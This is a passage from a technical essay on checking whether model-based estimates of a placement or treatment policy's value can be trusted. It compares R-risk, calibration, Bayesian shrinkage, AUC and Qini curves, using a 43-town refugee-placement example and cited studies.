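Statisticians have proposed criteria aimed at the effect itself. The one that did best on average in Doutreligne and Varoquaux's experiments is the *R-risk*. For two towns, let $A_i$ be 1 if person $i$ went to South and 0 if they went to North. Let $e_i$ be the chance that the logging policy would send such a person to South, $m_i$ the average outcome of similar people across both towns, and $\hat\tau_i$ the model's predicted gain from South over North. The R-risk is the average of

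$$\big[(Y_i - m_i) - (A_i - e_i)\,\hat\tau_i\big]^2.$$

If $e_i$ is 0.5 and the predicted gain is 0.2, people like this should do 0.1 better than average in South and 0.1 worse in North. The R-risk measures how well the actual outcomes fit that pattern. A model error that is the same in both towns cancels out of $\hat\tau_i$, so it does not affect the score.

The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Schuler, Tibshirani and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison of methods for model selection when estimating individual treatment effects*, ran 16 simulations, half with random assignment. In each, they fitted many models on 1,000 cases, used each of several criteria to pick a model on another 1,000, and tested the chosen models on a third set. The R-risk was the most consistent criterion, but ordinary prediction error also did well. In one simulation, the mean squared error of the estimated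 effects was 0.81 for the model picked by prediction error and 0.04 for the one picked by the R-risk. The resulting policies were still almost equally good, with average outcomes of 0.97 and 0.99, so a model can be good enough for choosing actions even when its estimates of their effects are inaccurate.

Schuler and colleagues also write that prediction error picked better policies than direct estimates of policy value did. Their detailed results are less clear-cut for IPW, one of those direct estimates. IPW picked the better policy in eight of the 14 simulations where the treatment had an effect. Prediction error did better in the other six, once by a wide margin (0.91 against 0.56).

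Curth and van der Schaar compared criteria for choosing among ten models and found that none was best in every setting. Even with random assignment, some criteria aimed at the effect picked models that predicted outcomes less accurately but estimated effects more accurately. Using a large family of simulations and three health data sets, Doutreligne and Varoquaux found that ordinary squared error was the worst criterion. An earlier version of their study, *How to select predictive models for causal inference?* (Doutreligne and Varoquaux, 2023), notes that prediction error had beaten the R-risk in half of Schuler and colleagues' simulations without random assignment. The later study deserves more weight because it covers a wider range of settings.

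One fix is to weight each squared error by one over the chance of the action taken, so that rare actions count as much as common ones. Curth and van der Schaar found that this made no difference, and Doutreligne and Varoquaux found little improvement in most cases. The weights correct for uneven assignment, but the criterion still measures errors in predicted outcomes rather than in the predicted differences between actions. In the 43-town example, the assignment was already even, so the weights would change nothing.

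The R-risk also has a weakness, because it gives little weight to errors where the logged data contain few examples of one of the actions. These are also the cases where a new policy can depart furthest from past practice. Doutreligne and Varoquaux show that the R-risk equals the squared error in the effect, weighted by $e(1-e)$, plus a term that is the same for every model. The weight is 0.25 for people whom the logging policy sent to either town with equal probability, but only about 0.01 for people whom it sent to South 1% of the time.

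*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) gives held-out error a more limited role. It advises analysts to discard outcome models that predict hardly better than a constant, then choose among the rest by their estimated policy value on held-out data. Schuler and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that the second step is a good way to choose a model. But they found that such estimates had little bias, and they consider the estimates suitable for judging the final policy.

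### When a low error does limit the bias

Held-out error is relevant to a policy's value because, by the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, a model with a small enough error on logged pairs cannot be far wrong about a policy that stays close to past practice. Doutreligne and Varoquaux (2023) describe a related result by Johansson and colleagues, which bounds the error in treatment effects using the error in outcomes and the similarity of treated and untreated patients. A defender of model-based evaluation can therefore argue that low error and good overlap together are enough to trust a model's estimate of a policy's value.

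The model's error must be very low to guarantee an accurate estimate. Suppose the agency wants the estimate guaranteed to be within 0.03 of the truth. If the logging policy chose between two towns with a fair coin, the model's root mean squared error must be at most 0.021, which would add 0.00045 to the Brier score. With 43 towns, each equally likely to be chosen, it must be at most 0.0046, which would add 0.00002. Even an analyst who knew the score of a perfect model would need about 70 million test cases to measure the Brier score that precisely.

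An analyst who doesn't know how much of the score comes from randomness in the outcome can still treat all of it as model error. In the 43-town example, this gives a root mean squared error of at most 0.45 and a bias of at most 3.0. The bound on bias is useless because an employment rate can't exceed 1. The approach works better for outcomes with little randomness and for policies that change little.

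Li recommends checking the held-out error separately for each treatment, along with calibration and the results of other kinds of model. Separate errors would reveal the problem in the ridge regression example, where the model halves the effect of a personal characteristic in the rarely used location A. Suppose $b = 1$, the outcomes have noise with variance 1, and 1% of 33,000 people went to A. The mean squared error is 1.0025 overall but 1.25 in A. With 330 people in A, the standard error there is about 0.10, so the excess of about 0.25 would probably be noticeable.

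In the 43-town example, however, the Brier score is about 0.204 in every town, because the errors vary from person to person. The overestimate would show up only among the few people whom the agency happened to send to the town the policy picks for them. To find those people, the analyst needs the policy as well as the model.

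## Calibration

A person either finds work or doesn't, so a single outcome can't show whether a predicted chance of 0.30 was right. A calibration check instead compares the average prediction in a group with the share who find work. Of every 100 people with a prediction near 0.30, about 30 should find work. Averaging removes much of the luck that hides a model's errors in a Brier score. A policy's value is also an average, but whether calibration is good evidence for it depends on which cases are averaged.

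### The calibration curve and its summaries

To draw a calibration curve, an analyst sorts held-out cases into bins by their predictions, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plots the share of people who found work in each bin against the bin's average prediction. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) counts 82 major metrics, most of which summarise some aspect of this plot.

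The *calibration slope* is the slope of a line fitted to the outcomes against the predictions. A slope of 1 means the predictions have the right spread. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the average. For yes-or-no outcomes, analysts usually fit this line on a log-odds scale, but the examples below use plain probabilities to keep the arithmetic simple.

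The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between predictions and outcomes across the bins. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ cases, with average prediction $\bar p_b$ and average outcome $\bar y_b$, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar y_b - \bar p_b\big|.$$

Errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin, so a binned expected calibration error (ECE) can underestimate the true calibration error but, apart from sampling noise, never overestimate it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves this and gives an example in which the true calibration error is 0.5 but the ECE with two bins is close to zero.

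*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes four levels. Mean calibration requires only that the average prediction match the overall rate. Weak calibration also requires a calibration slope of 1, and moderate calibration requires the whole curve to follow the diagonal. Strong calibration, which the paper calls utopic, requires the prediction to be right for every combination of the model's inputs. If the town is one of the inputs and the agency assigned towns at random, strong calibration, unlike the lower levels, would guarantee the right value for any policy that used only those inputs and stayed within past practice.

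In the 43-town example, the predictions on logged cases vary for two reasons. People's true chances differ, with a variance of 0.15² = 0.0225, and the model makes errors, with a variance of 0.05² = 0.0025. The slope is the share of the total that comes from true differences:

$$\frac{0.0225}{0.0225 + 0.0025} = 0.9.$$

If the true chances are normally distributed, the ECE with very fine bins is about 0.013. Few analysts would worry about that ECE or a calibration slope of 0.9. With 1,000 test cases, the slope has a standard error of about 0.09, so they could not tell 0.9 from 1. That sample would still meet the minimum that Van Calster and colleagues mention for a precise calibration curve, 200 people with the outcome and 200 without.

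A careful analyst with more data might notice the slope and correct it by pulling every prediction a tenth of the way towards 0.34:

$$\tilde\mu_i(a) = 0.34 + 0.9\,\big(\hat\mu_i(a) - 0.34\big).$$

The curve now follows the diagonal exactly and the ECE is zero. But the average of each person's highest prediction falls only from 0.45 to 0.44, and the model still predicts a gain of about 0.10 from a policy that produces none.

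The correction does so little because the calibration curve mostly reflects differences between people. Someone with a prediction of 0.60 usually has better prospects than someone with a prediction of 0.20, and such differences account for nine tenths of the variation in the logged predictions. But the policy only compares the 43 predictions for each person, and all of the variation among those is error.

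### Calibrated over which cases?

A model can be calibrated for one group of cases and badly miscalibrated for another. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease developed on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres. When other researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its risk estimates were too high and too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.63.

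For a policy, calibration matters in four groups of cases: all logged cases, those that received a given action, those in a given subgroup of people, and those whose logged action is the one the new policy recommends. The table shows how the recalibrated model does on each group in the 43-town example, where the agency assigned towns by an even lottery.

| Cases compared | Average prediction | Share who find work |
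|---|---|---|
| All logged cases | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| Everyone sent to one particular town | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| A subgroup whose true chances average 0.50 | 0.484 | 0.500 |
| People sent to a town the policy does not recommend for them | 0.338 | 0.340 |
| People sent to the town the policy recommends for them | 0.439 | 0.340 |

Only the last row is directly relevant to the policy's value. Under an even lottery, the people who went to their recommended town are a random sample of everyone, so the gap of 0.10 in that row is the amount by which the policy's value is overestimated. If the lottery was uneven, each case needs to be weighted by one over the probability of its assignment. The gap doesn't show in the overall curve because only one case in 43 belongs to this group, and predictions that are about 0.002 too low for everyone else cancel it out.

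Separate calibration curves for each town don't show the model's errors here, because each town received a random mix of people and the errors follow no pattern within a town. Curves for subgroups help a little. In a subgroup whose true chances have a standard deviation of only 0.05, the original model's slope would be 0.5 instead of 0.9, because smaller real differences between people mask less of the error. If everyone in the subgroup had the same true chance, the slope would be zero.

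Recalibration also made the predictions in the subgroup row too low. They had correctly averaged 0.50 before recalibration pulled everyone's predictions towards 0.34. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) similarly notes that basing medical decisions on a moderately calibrated model does no harm on average across the population, but can do harm within subgroups. Lane describes a variant of the calibration plot, the grouping diagram, that splits each bin into the two kinds of case whose outcomes differ most. It can expose opposite errors that cancel within a bin, but analysts seldom use it.

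In an experiment with a robot arm, calibration fell sharply when the mix of actions changed. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, took a fixed model that predicts what the robot's camera will see next and gave each prediction a margin of error meant to contain the result 90% of the time. They then sampled from 192 recorded movements so that large movements, where the model errs more, became more common. Under the strongest shift, the margins contained the result only 55% of the time. Weighting the calibration cases to match the new mix raised this to 91%, but made the 500 cases equivalent to only 73 unweighted ones. Because Mittal and Gupta designed the shift themselves, every movement they needed was in the data and the weights were easy to estimate, but an agency with 43 towns may have neither advantage.

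Checking calibration again once the policy is in use can also mislead. Many medical models predict a patient's outcome without taking the treatment as an input. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that if such a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not improved their treatment decisions. Unchanged calibration means outcomes have not shifted, so the doctors either kept treating patients as before or changed treatment only where it made no difference.

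### Whether an accurate model is calibrated

Bastani and colleagues argue that their straight-line example passes a calibration check as well as an accuracy check, because a highly accurate model is "by construction well-calibrated". The average calibration gap is indeed small, since the expected calibration error can't exceed the model's root mean squared error against the true averages. But a calibration curve also shows how the gap varies across predictions, which can reveal the problem in this example.

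The line there fits almost everywhere but misses a sudden drop in the outcome at the highest treatment levels. If the drop has width ε = 0.03 and the cases are sorted into ten equal bins, the top bin holds the top tenth of treatment levels, because the prediction rises with the treatment level. Its average prediction is 0.936 of the maximum outcome, and its average outcome is 0.825. The ECE is only about 0.03, but the gap of 0.11 in the top bin would stand out on a plot, especially as the data have no noise. With 100 bins, the top bin would have an average prediction of 0.98 and an average outcome of 0.17.

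Narrower drops are harder to detect with a calibration curve. At ε = 0.001, the calibration gap in the top tenth of predictions is about 0.004, yet the estimate of the policy's value is still too high by nearly the maximum outcome. Calibration can therefore miss the error when the model is extremely accurate, but at ε = 0.03, where the model explains 88% of the variance, an analyst would see a warning in an ordinary calibration curve.

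In the ridge regression example, the overall calibration curve looks right even though the penalty halves the effect of a personal characteristic in the rarely used location A. If 1% of people went to A, the slope of the curve is 1.0025 overall but 2 within A. With 330 people in A and a noise variance of 1, the standard error of the slope within A is about 0.11, so a separate curve for A would clearly show the error. With ten people in A, the standard error would be 0.63 and the analyst would probably miss the error.

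A slope above 1 means that the predictions are too cautious, but they still create the false gain here because they make A look better than it is for people with poor prospects. Doubling the predictions for A removes the false gain because they are all wrong by the same factor, whereas in the 43-town example the errors differ from person to person.

Bastani and colleagues' refugee simulation is closer to the 43-town example. They report good calibration curves for every model they fitted, although every model predicted gains that the simulation's design made impossible.

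### Stronger kinds of calibration

Some computer scientists define calibration by what it guarantees to a person who acts on the predictions. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) lists two guarantees. "No surprises" means that the person's average loss equals the loss they expected from the predictions. "No regrets" means that no other way of turning those predictions into actions would have done better. The paper shows that ordinary calibration provides the first guarantee, which appears to rule out overoptimistic estimates.

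*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) uses the chance of rain as an example. Taking an umbrella changes how much the rain bothers someone but not whether it rains, so the person can check the forecast against the weather either way. But when an agency chooses a town, it also chooses which of 43 predictions it can check against an outcome.

The same assumption underlies *decision calibration*, which Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, introduced for predictions with many possible outcomes, such as which skin disease a patient has. Full calibration would require the right frequencies among all patients who receive the same list of probabilities, and the data needed for this can grow exponentially with the number of diseases. Zhao and colleagues ask for less. Let $\ell(y,a)$ be the loss from action $a$ when the outcome is $y$, let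 $\delta$ be a rule that turns predictions $\hat p$ into actions, and let $\hat Y$ be an outcome drawn from the predicted probabilities. A model is decision calibrated for a set of losses and rules if, for all of them,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat Y, \delta(\hat p))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y, \delta(\hat p))\big].$$

The left side is the loss the model predicts, and the right side is the true loss. When the number of actions is limited, Zhao and colleagues' algorithm can achieve this with a manageable amount of data.

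The definition can be extended to refugee placement by treating a person's "outcome" as a list of 43 results, one for each town. The equation then means that the model's estimate of the policy's value is correct, which is what the agency wants to know. But checking this directly would require every person's result in all 43 towns. With only one result per person, the analyst has to use IPW again to weight the matching cases.

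Zhao and colleagues' definition covers rules that use only the predictions. For rules that also use a person's characteristics directly, they point to *multicalibration*, which requires calibration within each of many overlapping groups. Multicalibration could help with estimating a policy's value if one of those groups were the people whose logged town matches the policy's recommendation. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) takes a similar approach, defining its groups by the action that would be best according to the predictions.

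Correcting the predictions changes the policy. Suppose the analyst finds that the original model's predictions for recommended towns are 0.11 too high and lowers them to match. The prediction for a typical person's best town drops from 0.45 to 0.34, so the policy now recommends their second-best town, which has a prediction of about 0.43. That prediction is also wrong. The analyst can keep the old policy and accept the corrected estimate, or choose a new policy and check again. Repeating the check many times on the same data would eventually fit the noise in that data.

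Another approach is to calibrate predicted differences between actions. With two towns, let $\hat\tau$ be the predicted gain from South over North and $\tau$ the true gain. *Calibration Error for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2022) defines the calibration function as the average true gain among people with the same predicted gain. If the two are always equal, a policy that sends people to South whenever $\hat\tau$ is positive has the gain that the model predicts, compared with sending everyone to North:

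$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tau\,\mathbf{1}(\hat\tau>0)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat\tau\,\mathbf{1}(\hat\tau>0)\big].$$

Ordinary calibration does not guarantee this. The argument works because the policy depends only on $\hat\tau$. With 43 towns there are 42 predicted gains over North, and whether the policy uses one of them depends on the other 41, so calibrating each separately is no longer enough.

Even with two actions, calibration of predicted effects is hard to measure because nobody's effect is observed. In *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions*, Hoogland, Efthimiou and colleagues (2022) estimate a calibration slope by comparing treated patients' outcomes with their estimated outcomes without treatment, and untreated patients' outcomes with their estimated outcomes with treatment. They tested the method in 500 simulated trials at each of several sample sizes.

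The slope was always exactly 1 when measured on the data used to fit the model, so it was uninformative. The researchers tried to correct it with the bootstrap, which refits the model on data sets resampled from the original, but the corrected slopes were still too favourable. With 500 patients, the typical errors were 0.29 and 0.38 for two versions of the correction, compared with 0.28 for the uncorrected slope. In an independent sample of 1,000 patients, the estimated slope was unbiased, with a typical error of 0.19. An agency that wants to check its predicted effects therefore needs to keep some data out of the fitting.

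*Causal isotonic calibration for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2023) recalibrates predicted effects and reuses the data in rotation, so the analyst doesn't need a separate calibration sample. *Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects* (2025) reported that there was still no statistical test of whether predicted effects are moderately calibrated.

Researchers who study sequences of decisions have started to apply calibration to policy evaluation. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a model fitted to one policy's data can rank situations well under another policy but get the scale of their values wrong. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calibrates an estimator that weights logged data towards the new policy. Calibration reduced the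 estimator's average error in policy value from 2.99 to 0.71 on a set of standard benchmarks and from 0.176 to 0.110 on a simulated pole-balancing task. Calibration that targets the new policy can therefore improve estimates of its value, though some error remained in both tests.

### The Bayesian reply

Defenders of model-based evaluation respond to the winner's curse with an argument that does not rely on any of these checks. A Bayesian analyst starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over what the truth might be, and updates it with the data. The average of the updated distribution is the *posterior mean*. Bansak and colleagues argue that posterior means are less vulnerable to the curse because they are right on average given all the observed data, including the data used to choose the policy.

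If $\hat\mu_i(a)$ is the posterior mean of person $i$'s chance in town $a$, then by definition $\mathbb{E}[\mu_i(a)\mid\text{data}] = \hat\mu_i(a)$ for every town. The policy's choice $g_i$ is computed from the same data, so knowing which town won adds no information, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_i(g_i)\mid\text{data}] = \hat\mu_i(g_i).$$

The estimate of the policy's value is then right on average, however many towns the policy chooses from. A prediction that is high because of noise does not bias this estimate, since the prior has already lowered it by the right amount. The argument is valid, and once the model accounts for how past assignment worked, it requires neither a separate test set nor known assignment probabilities.

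Bansak and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior estimates depend on "whether the prior is reasonable". In the 43-town example, the right prior is that each person has the same chance in every town and that these chances vary between people around 0.34. A person's posterior mean is then almost exactly the average of their 43 predictions, and it is the same for every town. The estimated value of any policy is therefore 0.34, with no false gain.

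Under a different prior, a person's chances in different towns might be independent draws with mean 0.34 and standard deviation 0.15. The posterior mean is then 0.34 plus nine tenths of the difference between the prediction and 0.34, which is the recalibrated prediction from earlier, with its false gain of 0.10. Pulling all predictions towards one average would be the right correction if one person's chances varied as much between towns as chances vary between people. The predictions don't fit this prior, because each person's 43 predictions have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the prior implies about 0.16.

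In this example, the analyst should shrink each prediction towards the person's own average across the towns. The right amount of shrinkage depends on how much the towns truly differ for one person. If those true differences have standard deviation $\tau_d$ and the errors have standard deviation 0.05, the analyst should keep a share $\tau_d^2/(\tau_d^2 + 0.05^2)$ of each prediction's distance from the person's average. The table compares the two kinds of shrinkage when differences and errors are both normal, with gains measured relative to random placement.

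| True differences between towns, $\tau_d$ | Gain predicted by the model | After shrinking towards 0.34 | Share of distance to keep | After shrinking towards the person's average (equals the true gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Shrinking towards 0.34 lowers the predicted gain by less than 0.02 in every row, whether most of that gain is false or real.

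The last column assumes that the analyst knows $\tau_d$. An analyst who assumes 0.05 when the towns don't differ at all will keep half of each distance and predict a gain of about 0.05 where there is none. One who assumes 0.03 when the truth is 0.05 will instead underestimate the gain, predicting 0.04 when the true gain is 0.08. Bansak and colleagues think their own models may do something similar, detecting enough of the differences between locations to find a good assignment while still understating them.

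Their models only partly fit the Bayesian argument. The gradient-boosted trees from their original study are not Bayesian, so they appeal to regularisation instead. For newer data they use Bayesian additive regression trees, which sum many small trees under a prior that favours simple ones. They fit a separate model for each large location and one shared model for the small ones. A separate model doesn't use data on how similar people fared elsewhere, so its prior pulls predictions towards that location's typical outcome rather than the person's average across locations. This matters little when there is plenty of data per location, because the errors are then small under any prior.

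Logged data can help determine how much to shrink the predictions. If past assignment was random, the analyst can take each held-out person's prediction for their actual town, subtract the average of their 43 predictions, and measure how strongly employment rises with the difference. The slope estimates the share of that difference to keep. Predictions that need no shrinkage would give a slope of 1, and in the 43-town example the slope is 0. With 1,000 test cases the standard error is about 0.29, which is small enough to distinguish 0 from 1 but not 0 from 0.26. The check is far less noisy than IPW because it uses every logged case. But it assumes that one slope fits all the predictions, including the extreme ones that the policy picks and those for towns that received few people.

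## AUC and other ranking measures

Unlike held-out error and calibration, AUC depends only on the order of a model's predictions, not their size. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who found work had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counted as half. A model that orders people at random scores 0.5, and one that puts everyone who found work above everyone who did not scores 1.

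AUC stands for "area under the curve", meaning the ROC curve. For each possible cut-off, the analyst calculates the share of people with predictions above it, separately for those who found work and those who did not, and plots the first share against the second. The area under this curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen person who found work has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen person who did not, counting ties as half.

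### An AUC worked out by hand

The table shows invented predictions for six people, each for the town where the agency sent them.

| Person | Prediction | Found work? | Prediction plus 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | yes | 0.72 |
| B | 0.45 | no | 0.65 |
| C | 0.38 | no | 0.58 |
| D | 0.33 | yes | 0.53 |
| E | 0.27 | no | 0.47 |
| F | 0.15 | no | 0.35 |

Two people found work and four did not, which makes eight pairs. Person A ranks above all four who did not, and person D ranks above two of them. The model orders six of the eight pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75.

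Adding 0.20 to every prediction leaves their order, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. But it raises the average prediction from 0.35 to 0.55, when only a third of these people found work.

The same holds for any change that preserves the order. Suppose an analyst in the 43-town example halved the distance between each prediction and 0.34. The AUC would not change, and the policy would still pick the same town for each person, but the predicted gain would fall from 0.11 to about 0.055. AUC therefore says nothing about how large a gain to expect. (Ranking accuracy for reward models, which score a language model's answers, has the same limitation.)

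### Comparing people and comparing towns

AUC compares different people, each in the town where the agency sent them. A placement policy compares different towns for the same person. A model can do the first well and the second no better than chance, as the 43-town example shows. When true chances and predictions are both normally distributed,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\rho\,\sigma}{2\sqrt{\pi}\;m(1-m)},$$

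where $m$ is the average chance of finding work (0.34), $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of people's true chances (0.15), and $\rho$ is the correlation between predictions and true chances. The true chances themselves have $\rho = 1$ and an AUC of 0.69. The flawed model has $\rho = 0.95$ and an AUC of 0.68. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error is about 0.02, so an analyst could not detect the difference even if they knew the best possible score. Yet the model's ranking of the 43 towns for any one person is pure noise.

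Like the calibration curve, AUC mostly reflects differences between people. If the standard deviation of the true chances were 0.05 instead of 0.15, the same model errors would give an AUC of 0.54, but the false gain would still be 0.11.

A calibration check limited to people whom the agency happened to send to their recommended town reveals the overestimate, but AUC for the same people does not. Their AUC is about 0.69, slightly higher than for everyone. The highest of 43 errors is large for everyone and varies little from person to person, so it barely changes how people are ranked.

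AUC, like the Brier score, depends little on rarely used towns. A town that received 1% of arrivals appears in about 2% of the pairs, so errors there can change the AUC by at most about 0.02.

A useful model can also have a low AUC. Suppose each person has a 0.5 chance of finding work in one of two towns and a 0.3 chance in the other, but the better town differs between people. If the agency assigned towns by coin toss, a model that knew every chance exactly would have an AUC of only 0.60. Using the model to send each person to their better town would raise the employment rate from 0.40 to 0.50.

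AUC has helped developers decide which model to use both to choose placements and to predict their results. Bastani and colleagues describe how the developers of Annie MOORE, a placement tool for an American resettlement agency, compared several models of employment. Two had clearly higher AUCs than the simpler ones, and the developers chose one of these, a penalised logistic regression, because it was also reasonably well calibrated. They then used its predictions to estimate the gain from the tool's placements.

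### Uplift and Qini curves

The customers most likely to buy may be people who would have bought anyway, so marketing analysts rank customers by predicted *uplift*, the expected effect of an action such as a discount on a person's outcome. They need data from a randomised trial to test the ranking.

Suppose an agency tosses a coin to decide which of 1,000 people receive job coaching, and a model fitted on other people ranks the 1,000 by predicted uplift. Among the 200 ranked highest, 45 of the 100 who received coaching found work, compared with 30 of the 100 who did not. The actual uplift in this group is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15. An *uplift curve* plots this difference for the top 1%, the top 2% and so on, up to the whole sample.

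A *Qini curve* plots the number of extra successes among the people treated, here 45 − 30 = 15. (If the treated and untreated groups differ in size, the analyst first rescales the untreated count.) Suppose that over the whole sample, 190 of the 500 coached people and 170 of the 500 others found work. The curve then ends at 190 − 170 = 20. A random fifth of the sample would have contributed about 4 of these extra jobs, far fewer than the 15 in the model's top fifth. The *Qini coefficient* is the area between the curve and a straight line from the origin to the curve's end point, which represents random targeting.

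Definitions of uplift metrics vary, so published scores may not be comparable. For example, *About evaluation metrics for contextual uplift modeling* (2021) notes that some versions rank treated and untreated people together and others rank them separately.

Unlike AUC, these curves compare people who received different actions. Predicting who will find work does not improve a model's curve if the model cannot predict whom the coaching helps. If the 43-town example had only two towns, the flawed model would still have an AUC of 0.68, but its Qini curve on fresh data would stay close to zero, because neither town is better for anyone.

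The height of the curve can also serve as an estimate of a policy's value. *Qini Curves for Multi-Armed Treatment Rules* (Sverdrup, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines this height as the average gain, at each budget, from treating the people whom the model ranks highest. When the assignment probabilities are known, IPW can estimate this gain on a test sample not used to fit the model. The Qini coefficient, however, would stay the same if every predicted uplift doubled, so it cannot confirm the size of the predicted gain.

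Sverdrup and colleagues extend the curve to several treatments. In their synthetic example, a budget of 0.2 produces a gain of 0.54 with the first treatment alone, 0.60 with the second alone, and 0.75 when the policy can assign either one to each person. The method could in principle cover a choice among towns, but with 43 towns the IPW estimates would again depend on few matching cases.

### When ranking measures pick the wrong model

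Analysts often use the Qini coefficient, or the area under the uplift curve (AUUC), to choose between models. *UpliftBench* (Li, 2026) tested how well this works with 12 methods of estimating uplift and 25 data sets from seven families. The true effects are unknown for most of the data sets, so the main findings come from two families.

The first, IHDP, combines real records from an infant health programme with simulated outcomes, so the true effects are known. Across 100 simulated versions, Li ranked six methods by Qini and by the accuracy of their estimated effects. The two rankings were unrelated on average, with a mean rank correlation of 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.16). When two methods were compared, Qini ranked the more accurate one higher 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, while AUUC did so 73% of the time. In one version, the method with the best Qini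 score had the least accurate effect estimates.

At each depth, the Qini curve equals the uplift curve multiplied by the number of treated people up to that point, which varies with the order in which treated and untreated people happen to appear. Li's tests suggest that this weighting causes the difference between the two measures, but they do not explain why it matters so much on IHDP. Qini did much better on two other families with known effects and continuous outcomes, where its correlations were 0.48 and 0.39 and AUUC had no clear advantage. Extreme outcomes do not explain Qini's weaker result on IHDP, since they were most common in a family where Qini worked.

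The second finding concerns Jobs, a set of ten overlapping splits of data from a job-training study. Each model's policy treats everyone whose predicted effect is zero or higher. Across the models, Qini, AUUC and a third ranking measure correlated at about −0.25 with the policy's value, which Li estimated by IPW from the study's randomised part. Choosing a model by any of the three measures was no better than choosing at random. Choosing by estimated policy value improved the average outcome by about 0.021 over a random choice.

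Part of the problem is that adding the same amount to every predicted effect changes who is above zero but not the ranking. When Li replaced zero with a cut-off chosen from the data, the loss from selecting by Qini fell by 81%, from about 0.025 to 0.005. The loss disappeared when the policy treated a fixed share of people, because only the order matters then.

The Jobs evidence is weaker than the IHDP evidence because all ten splits reuse one sample and Li selected and evaluated the models on the same people, which may favour selection by estimated policy value. The point about cut-offs is logical, so it does not depend on these data. In work on policies that treat a fixed share of people, Li also separates choosing a scoring rule from deciding whether to trust the estimated value of the resulting policy. Even a ranking measure that always picked the best model would not show whether that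 estimate can be trusted.

### Good discrimination after a harmful change

A hospital might recheck a model's AUC after doctors start using it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows why a high or rising AUC at that point does not mean patients are better off.

Its main example is a hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people. The hospital fits a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, then gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the policy withholds the treatment from the patients it helps.

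In a hypothetical example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours and a 60% chance of surviving six months, with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours and a 40% chance with radiotherapy or 20% without. When the new policy withdraws radiotherapy from the second group, overall survival falls from 50% to 40%, but the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. AUC rises because the model already ranked these patients lower, and withdrawing their treatment widens the gap in survival between the groups.

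A policy that helps patients can lower the AUC. Suppose half the patients have a 40% risk of a heart attack and half have a 10% risk, and doctors start giving the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. The share of patients who have a heart attack falls from 25% to 15%, but the AUC also falls, from 0.70 to 0.60. A hospital that watched only the AUC might withdraw a useful policy.

The paper proves its results for a simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a past policy that treated either everyone or no one. In its numerical experiments, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. The experiments do not measure how often this happens in hospitals. The researchers recommend randomising which caregivers have access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes.

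The harm to these patients is a separate problem from an inflated estimate of a policy's value. The policy in the 43-town example harms nobody, although its estimated value is too high. The radiotherapy policy does harm whether or not anyone estimates its value, even though the model correctly predicts survival under the old practice. If the hospital used those predictions to forecast survival under the new policy, it would expect 50% survival when the true figure would be 40%. That error would arise because the predictions are for survival when everyone receives radiotherapy, not because the policy selected noisy predictions.

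### When a ranking by risk is enough

A high AUC is good evidence that a model can find people at high risk, at least among people like those in the test data and under similar care. This is useful when other evidence shows that the benefit of an action rises with risk. If a drug cuts everyone's risk of a heart attack by a quarter, it lowers a 20% risk by 5 percentage points and a 4% risk by 1. Ranking patients by risk then also ranks them by benefit. The total benefit still depends on the drug's effect and on the patients' actual risks, neither of which AUC measures.

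*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) used five randomised trials to examine whether people at higher risk benefit more. The trials covered grants to very poor households in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people with worse expected outcomes benefited more on average, but the effects also varied a great deal for reasons unrelated to risk.

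Sharma and Wilder also simulated accurate estimates of each person's benefit by giving the model part of the outcome data in advance. Targeting by these estimates did substantially better than targeting by risk. The data in most of the trials were not good enough to produce them without that help, so ranking by risk may still be a reasonable choice when an agency knows little about who benefits most.

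## Stability checks and sample splitting

Held-out error, calibration and AUC all assess a single fitted model. To guard against overoptimistic estimates, analysts can also refit the model on many slightly different data sets to see whether the predicted gain changes, or evaluate the policy with a second model fitted on separate data. Both methods depend on the models making different errors.

### Refitting on bootstrap samples

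A *bootstrap sample* is a data set of the same size as the original, drawn from the original cases with replacement, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. A typical stability check works as follows:

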